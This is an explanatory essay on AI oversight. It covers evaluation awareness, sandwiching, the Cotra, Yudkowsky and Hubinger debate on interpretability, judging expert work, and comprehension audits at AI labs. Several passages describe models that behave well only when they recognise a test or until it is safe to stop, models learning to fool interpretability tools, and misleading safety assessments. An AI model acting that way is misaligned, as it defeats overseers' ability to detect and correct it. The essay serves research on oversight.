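The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos behaved better because it was suspicious. How often it has the same suspicion in ordinary use also matters. A model that always thought it might be in a test would have no occasion to behave differently, at least until it found a reliable way to tell tests from real work. The danger comes from a model that can tell them apart, as a cook might be careful only when they recognise the inspector.

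Ordinary users have some evidence that a test can't provide, because they see how a model behaves on real tasks. But each user may not notice a wrong answer and sees only a few conversations, while developers can examine many more. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues describe three stages of oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents. They interviewed 25 experts about how AI systems may become harder to oversee at each stage. Monitoring and investigation can reveal behaviour that a model hid during an audit, but only once the model is in use.

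### Looking inside the model

Patients cannot inspect a doctor's thoughts, so researchers can learn little from experiments with lay users about an overseer's ability to examine a model's internal workings. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal in March 2021 and thought she paid too little attention to this ability.

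Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 contained a great deal of medical knowledge, but he was worried because nobody knew where that knowledge was or how to make the model use it. He had more hope for research that looked for the knowledge inside the model than for research that applied pressure from outside, for example by rewarding better answers. If people understood superhuman systems no better than they understood GPT-3, he expected everyone to die.

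Cotra changed her description of the challenge to put less weight on human feedback. She was interested in research on models' internal workings but doubted that tools resembling neuroscience would be enough once a model used concepts that people lacked. She also wanted researchers to keep working on tasks where the model knew more than its supervisors, because progress on those tasks was easy to see.

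Hubinger feared that people trying to produce good medical advice would spend most of their time on details specific to medicine. He preferred asking them to make GPT-3 answer truthfully. Cotra replied that this might lead to a lot of work on errors people could easily notice, and that it was harder to get the model to add to what people already knew. Hubinger said her reply made him more convinced of the proposal's value.

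Yudkowsky regarded sandwiching as a separate and potentially interesting problem. Researchers could try to build a system that didn't fool easily fooled people, then check the result with people who were harder to fool. He attached two conditions, which apply to all the sandwiching experiments. Researchers mustn't try too many times, presumably because they might eventually find a method that fools both groups, and the system mustn't be so capable that it anticipates the second check.

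They also discussed a model that behaves well only until it is safe for it to stop. Shah suggested that overseers with tools for seeing how a model reasoned could reward right answers reached for the right reasons. Cotra was wary of this because a model trained using those tools might just learn to look good to them. Hubinger thought that risk was manageable during training, but that it would be too late once a model was actively trying to trick the tools. He thought they were mainly useful for helping developers avoid training such a model. Yudkowsky expected the tools to reveal at least a few warning signs, which developers racing against one another might ignore.

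Cotra accepted that her projects weren't designed to solve this problem, though she hoped researchers would find milder forms of it in weaker models and learn from them. The results with lay judges are therefore more informative about models that make honest mistakes, or that training has made too persuasive, than about models that deliberately behave well under supervision. Evidence from inside a model also needs someone who can interpret it. The colleague in Wentworth's example read the model's workings correctly, but their boss drew the wrong conclusion.

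### Judging work that one could not have done

People often judge things they couldn't make themselves. A reviewer of Wentworth's argument objected that it leaves out the main hope behind delegating research, which is that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were mostly false, the reviewer added, even someone who had found a way to align AI would fail to convince the people who needed to know.

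Other readers pointed to large companies, whose chief executives could not personally design an aircraft or a telephone. Wentworth replied that such cases usually work because the person in charge could have done any given part of the work, or because the part is a standard product. He offered his uncle as a counterexample. The uncle had hired someone to write an app for his septic-tank business, and he could see that the app was slow and full of bugs, but he couldn't recognise a competent developer before paying for the work.

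One reader noted that outsiders can judge some very difficult projects by their outcome. John F. Kennedy, for example, did not need to understand rockets to know whether astronauts had landed on the moon. Wentworth largely agreed, and both thought that nobody yet has an equally clear way to see whether alignment research has succeeded. The failure in the uncle's case was at least visible, but a wrong theory of how to control a superhuman system might look fine until someone relied on it.

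Film critics judge camerawork without operating a camera, yet many people fear that students who never write code won't be able to judge code written by AI. *Can You Judge without Doing?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts such cases by whether the quality of the work depends entirely on features that anyone can observe in the finished product or also on how someone made it. It further divides both groups by whether evaluators can learn what they need from others or only by doing the work themselves. The paper predicts that as people stop doing the work, they will lose the ability to judge it in some fields but not all.

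A formal proof is an extreme example of the first kind, because a program can check everything that matters about its validity in the finished text. A safety report is closer to the second. If it states that a model passed 20 tests, the reader also needs to know whether the researchers ran another 80 and left them out.

The paper recommends training on simulated examples when quality is visible in the product, and keeping records of the process when it isn't. Where neither is practical, it recommends that people keep doing a modest amount of the work themselves. An overseer could demand records of every experiment an AI system ran, which would expose the missing 80 tests. But the overseer can't fall back on doing some of the work if no person is capable of it.

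How much this helps therefore depends on the task. According to *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, some alignment research is easier to evaluate because experiments or formal methods can test it, and automating that part first could help with the more conceptual part. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that alignment research involves many tasks that are hard to supervise, so AI systems could produce a convincing but badly misleading safety assessment without intending to deceive. Developers might then unknowingly release a dangerous system.

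Other fields will face the same problem, which gives companies a commercial reason to work on it. *Can we safely automate alignment research* presents this as somewhat reassuring, but warns that mistakes in those fields may matter less and that solutions may come too late. The moon landing suggests looking first for results that would be hard to fake and that people can recognise without understanding how they were achieved.

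### What AI companies do at present

*Comprehension Audits* states that there is no documented case of leading AI companies using scalable oversight protocols in production, but companies may use methods they haven't described. The statement would also be false if any review of one model's work by another counted as a protocol, because the paper itself gives examples of such reviews. It quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff had "really no choice but to ask another" copy of the model to read the first one's output. It also describes automatic reviews at Anthropic, where people step in only for exceptions.

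The studies described so far do not contradict the statement if it is read more narrowly, as covering only procedures such as debate or step-by-step checking with a known error rate. Google DeepMind's debate training was an experiment. The reviewing features from Microsoft and GitHub are ordinary products, but the companies have not published how often these features miss mistakes. The experiments therefore test methods that companies might adopt, and provide little evidence of how well current oversight works.

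People at these companies may also be losing some of the knowledge that distinguishes them from lay users. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. *Comprehension Audits* points out that a person can approve such work without understanding it. The paper cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

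Wentworth mainly advises would-be clients to become more expert themselves, since even partial knowledge makes them harder to mislead. The audits are a way to make companies do this. Independent auditors would pick an important piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Those people would need to understand its design and the code's behavior thoroughly, and know its main findings well. If they failed, they would have to stop work on it until they could show that they understood it.

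This is still a proposal, and no company has shown that such audits would catch dangerous mistakes. They would also leave a large gap, since auditors would not expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour. The industry does not yet understand deep learning well enough to explain them.
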